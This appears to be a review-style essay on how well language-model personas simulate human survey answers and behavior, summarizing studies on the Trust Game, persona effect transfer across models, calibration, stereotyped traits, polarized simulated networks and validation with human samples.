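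Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, seem to have found the gap again. They compared 12 models with 15 human studies. With demographic personas, the models averaged 66 out of 100 on attitudes and 56 on behavior. But the behavior score comes from how much more often agents act a certain way in one condition than in another. If that ratio is r, and r is between 1 and 100,

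score = 50 + 50 × ln r / ln 100.

Suppose that 70% of people disclose something on a casual website and 50% do on a formal one. A simulation that reproduced these figures exactly would have an r of 1.4 and score only 54. A score of 95 requires a 63-fold difference. Because exaggerating the difference raises the score, we learn little from comparing 56 with 66.

Their comparison of personas is more informative. Personas written around the situation in each test raised the behavior score by about two points but lowered the attitude score by 11. When asked whether they shred personal documents, 754 of 759 agents with these personas chose the highest answer. With personas that described a general attitude to security, 461 did, and many of the others explained that they didn't own a shredder. The best persona for a survey may therefore be a poor one for simulating behavior.

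### What models expect and how they play

An easy way to spot a bad simulation before running it would be to ask the model what it expects its characters to do. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tried this with the Trust Game. The first player, the Trustor, receives $10 and sends any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending all $10 turns it into $30, but the Trustor may get nothing back, so the amount sent measures trust.

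Three models played the Trustor with 50 personas, each a demographic profile with randomly assigned Big Five traits. For each of nine attributes, such as age or openness, the researchers:

1. asked the model to predict how the attribute affects trust or giving, and ranked its levels accordingly
2. had the model play the game as each persona, and ranked the levels by the average amount sent
3. calculated the rank correlation between the two lists.

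The table gives the median correlation across the attributes.

| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without mention of the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The predictions were often roughly right but not reliable, and knowing the rules didn't improve them. With all three questions, the larger Llama model ranked education levels in nearly the opposite order to its play (−0.60). These figures are rough because an attribute with two levels can score only 1 or −1, and 50 personas leave few players at each level of an attribute like education.

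The models were much worse at predicting the size of the effects. When they estimated dollar amounts, they overstated the share of the variation in giving that openness explains by 54 to 56 percentage points.

A researcher who accepts that a model has the wrong expectations might try to correct them in the prompt, for example to simulate a society in which older people are more generous. Mannekote and colleagues first put each model's own beliefs in its prompt. The correlation between belief and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero in Gemma. They then supplied slightly altered belief rankings, which correlated at 0.80 with the originals. The models' play hardly followed these, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08.

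The researchers suspect that prompts can't easily override what a model learned in training. The form of the belief may also have mattered, because a ranking of groups doesn't specify how many dollars one 60-year-old should send. Chance probably affected the results too, since two of the three models followed heavily altered rankings better than slightly altered ones.

In the last experiment, a model predicted its own moves over six rounds against an opponent that returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5 whenever it had enough money. The model was given this rule, so only its own behavior was uncertain. Still, in most combinations of model and opponent, the average difference between the predicted amount and the amount sent grew the further ahead the model predicted.

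These tests compare a model with itself. A model could predict its own play perfectly and still play unlike any human, so consistency can't replace human data. The three models also date from 2024 and don't reason at length before answering, though the researchers think such reasoning might help. The newer models that Blandfort and Pawar tested still predicted their own behavior poorly, but those tests didn't use personas.

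### When the prompt or the model changes

Suppose that a simulation has passed its tests, and the researchers then reword the persona or switch to a newer model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied how much of an earlier measurement still holds. They varied 57 attributes one at a time, including age, risk tolerance and daily habits, while the model chose between answers A and B. For each persona they calculated

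z = log P(A) − log P(B),

and the effect of an attribute is the difference in z between two of its values. An effect of 1 would, for example, raise the probability of A from 50% to 73%.

The team used seven pairs of small open models, each pair a base model and a further-trained version of it. For each attribute and type of question, they estimated a gain, the number by which training multiplies the attribute's effect on answers. They fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in every type of question. Separate gains predicted OLMo-3's answers to the new questions somewhat better than one multiplier for all attributes, reducing the typical error from 1.05 to 1.01.

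These patterns didn't carry over well to other models. In 40 of 42 transfers, gains taken from another pair and rescaled predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new pair. The gains also predicted less well after the prompt was reworded. In all six pairs tested, newly fitted gains outperformed the rescaled old ones, and in three pairs the old gains did worse than ignoring the differences between attributes. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country, often did little harm.

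The old and new gains correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 before the team subtracted the gains' shared average, but at only 0.15 to 0.63 afterward, so a simple correlation would have hidden the loss. Most of the agreement came from the overall strength of the effects, and much less from which attributes mattered most.

Results for one-line personas may not apply to biographies either. A trait statement kept only 2% to 10% of its effect in the base models when the team put it into a detailed profile. Effects this small are sensitive to numerical precision, and the experiment doesn't show whether the other details counteracted the trait or the longer text diluted it.

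All these results concern the probabilities of two printed answers. Some of the questions are about decisions, but the model only picks a described option and doesn't act in an environment. The study shows that persona effects on answers can be fragile, but effects on actions may be more or less fragile than that.

### Why a more responsive model can be less accurate

It is tempting to choose the model that reacts most strongly to personas. Zhou and colleagues tested this rule on US opinion surveys, and in six of eight comparisons it picked a version that matched people less well. A likely reason is overconfidence. Suppose that 60% of a group answers yes. If the model gives yes a probability of p, its average loss is

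−[0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)].

Assigning the correct probability of 0.6 to yes gives a loss of 0.67, and a coin flip gives 0.69. A model that correctly predicts that this group tends to say yes, but gives yes a probability of 0.99, has a loss of 1.85, much worse than the coin flip.

A single adjustment can correct most of this. Dividing the model's log odds by 11, for instance, turns 99% into about 60%. When the team fitted such a divisor to human data for each model, the more responsive version matched the data almost as well as the less responsive one. The more responsive version was always the one with further training, so the comparison doesn't show that responsiveness itself causes a poor fit.

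Dividing by a constant can't change which of two groups is more likely to say yes. On a separate set of questions, the models got the direction of group differences right 57% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two random halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. A researcher who used these models to find out which group favors a policy more would get the wrong answer on at least three questions in ten.

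### Surveys show personas at their best

Personas also come through more strongly in some kinds of text than in others. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five models personas based on happiness, occupation, personality or politics. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted about everyday subjects. GPT-4o labeled the traits that each text expressed, and the researchers measured how mixed the labels were:

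entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log(number of possible labels).

The entropy is 0 if every text from a happy persona sounds happy, and 1 if half sound happy and half sound sad. If nine in ten sound happy, the entropy is 0.47, so middling values can still mean fairly consistent behavior.

Models were most consistent with their personas in surveys, essays and posts. In chats, they were not detectably more consistent on traits in their persona than on traits it didn't mention. But the researchers counted neutral texts as inconsistent, and a model playing a socialist has little reason to mention economics when asked about its favorite music. The weak results in chats are therefore due more to persona traits often not coming up than to models contradicting them.

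The models also filled in traits that nobody had assigned. Qwen2.5, for example, portrayed sad characters as less conscientious than happy ones, and economists as the only introverts among six occupations. A researcher simulating economists could therefore conclude that they are introverted when the model had added that stereotype itself.

### Personas that split a network

Personas may affect conduct too little or too much for a realistic simulation. They affected it too much in a social network simulated by Michailidis and colleagues, who based the personas on a US election survey. If a voter rated a group at 10 or below out of 100, for example, the persona included a statement that the agent hates that group. With the full personas, 500 agents formed almost no ties across party lines. Among US legislators on Twitter, 21.5% of ties cross party lines, though legislators aren't typical users.

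The personas had exaggerated the voters' views before the agents interacted. On a questionnaire, the gap between the agents' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points larger than among the voters they represented. Removing political statements from the agents' public profiles changed the network little, but removing them from the private personas changed it a lot. The segregation therefore came mostly from the agents' instructions and less from what they saw of each other.

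Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey records where people stand on each question but not how much they care about it, and a persona turns every answer into a standing instruction. To test whether other interests would make politics matter less, the researchers told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. The agents remained just as divided over politics. When the researchers removed the political statements, the agents divided over soccer instead, though less sharply.

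No version of the personas matched all the human data. Removing only the lists of loved and hated groups brought the agents' feelings into line with the survey but left the network segregated. Also removing the party and voting statements brought ties across party lines closer to real rates but made the agents' feelings milder than the voters'. Someone who checked only feelings could have judged the first version realistic, and someone who checked only ties could have judged the second realistic.

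The team therefore asks researchers to publish the exact personas and the rules used to produce them, test the effect of removing each part, and compare the results with several human findings. Researchers should also vary the factor they draw conclusions about. To conclude that a platform's design causes polarization, for example, they have to change the design while keeping the personas the same.

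### Validating a simulation for one use

Defenders of simulation can accept most of this evidence. To predict how people play a certain kind of game, a model doesn't need a stable personality, accurate self-reports, or traits that work as they do in people. Researchers can judge it by testing its predictions directly.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, show why a persona prompt has to be tested in a different game from the one it was written to match. An agent instructed to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might match human offers in a $20 dictator game perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense in a $5 game. The prompt "self-interested but fair" could work in both. Testing the prompts on held-out participants from the $20 game wouldn't reveal this difference, because both would predict those participants' offers well.

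The researchers began with a game in which players request an amount from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. The personas described how many steps ahead a player thinks. They found the mixture of personas that best matched fewer than 200 human players, then tested it on variants of the game. Irrelevant personas, such as historical figures and Myers-Briggs types, sometimes matched one variant but failed on others.

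For the main test, the researchers generated 883,320 new games by combining changes to the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. In the average game, the agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the same model did without personas. The ratio was 1.38 against game-theoretic equilibrium and 1.48 against a standard theory of limited strategic thinking. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to all 883,320, with a known margin of error. It doesn't extend to voting or to games outside the set, and agents that predict better than these alternatives may still not be accurate enough for a given purpose.

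How accurate a simulation has to be depends on its use. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out that a pilot study mainly needs the right direction of an effect, while calculating sample size also requires its magnitude and the spread of the answers. Replacing people requires everything to be right at once. In their study, 37 models answered a 68-item work survey using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to the human data, about the same as a statistical method without a language model (0.82). The employees' own answers scored 0.89.

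The simulated answers also showed effects that were not detected in people. The researchers tested seven chains of influence, in which one attitude affects an outcome through another. None had a detectable effect in the human data, but four were significant in the simulated data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a comparison with 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Even a pilot study therefore has to include cases in which people show no effect.

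High accuracy for individuals isn't enough either. Suppose a model overestimates donations by $1 for one party's supporters and underestimates them by $1 for the other's. Its overall average can be correct, but its estimate of the difference between the parties is off by $2. Personas that exaggerate group differences cause this kind of error. Hullman and colleagues conclude that simulated participants alone are suitable for exploring ideas but not for confirming a hypothesis.

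For confirmation, they recommend combining a large simulated sample with a smaller human one:

corrected average = simulated average + average of (human choice − simulated choice),

where the second term comes from people whose choices the model has also simulated. If 1,000 simulated players send $6.00 on average in the Trust Game, and 100 real people send $4.50 where their simulated versions send $6.20, the corrected average is 6.00 − 1.70 = $4.30. If the human sample represents the population, this removes the model's average error, whatever caused it.

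The simulated players make the estimate more precise only if they track differences between real people. Since two-hour interviews didn't noticeably reduce errors in economic games, the gain for behavior may be small. The human participants also have to perform the behavior being studied. If they only say how much they would send, their answers can be used to correct a simulation's stated intentions but not its predictions of what people will actually send.
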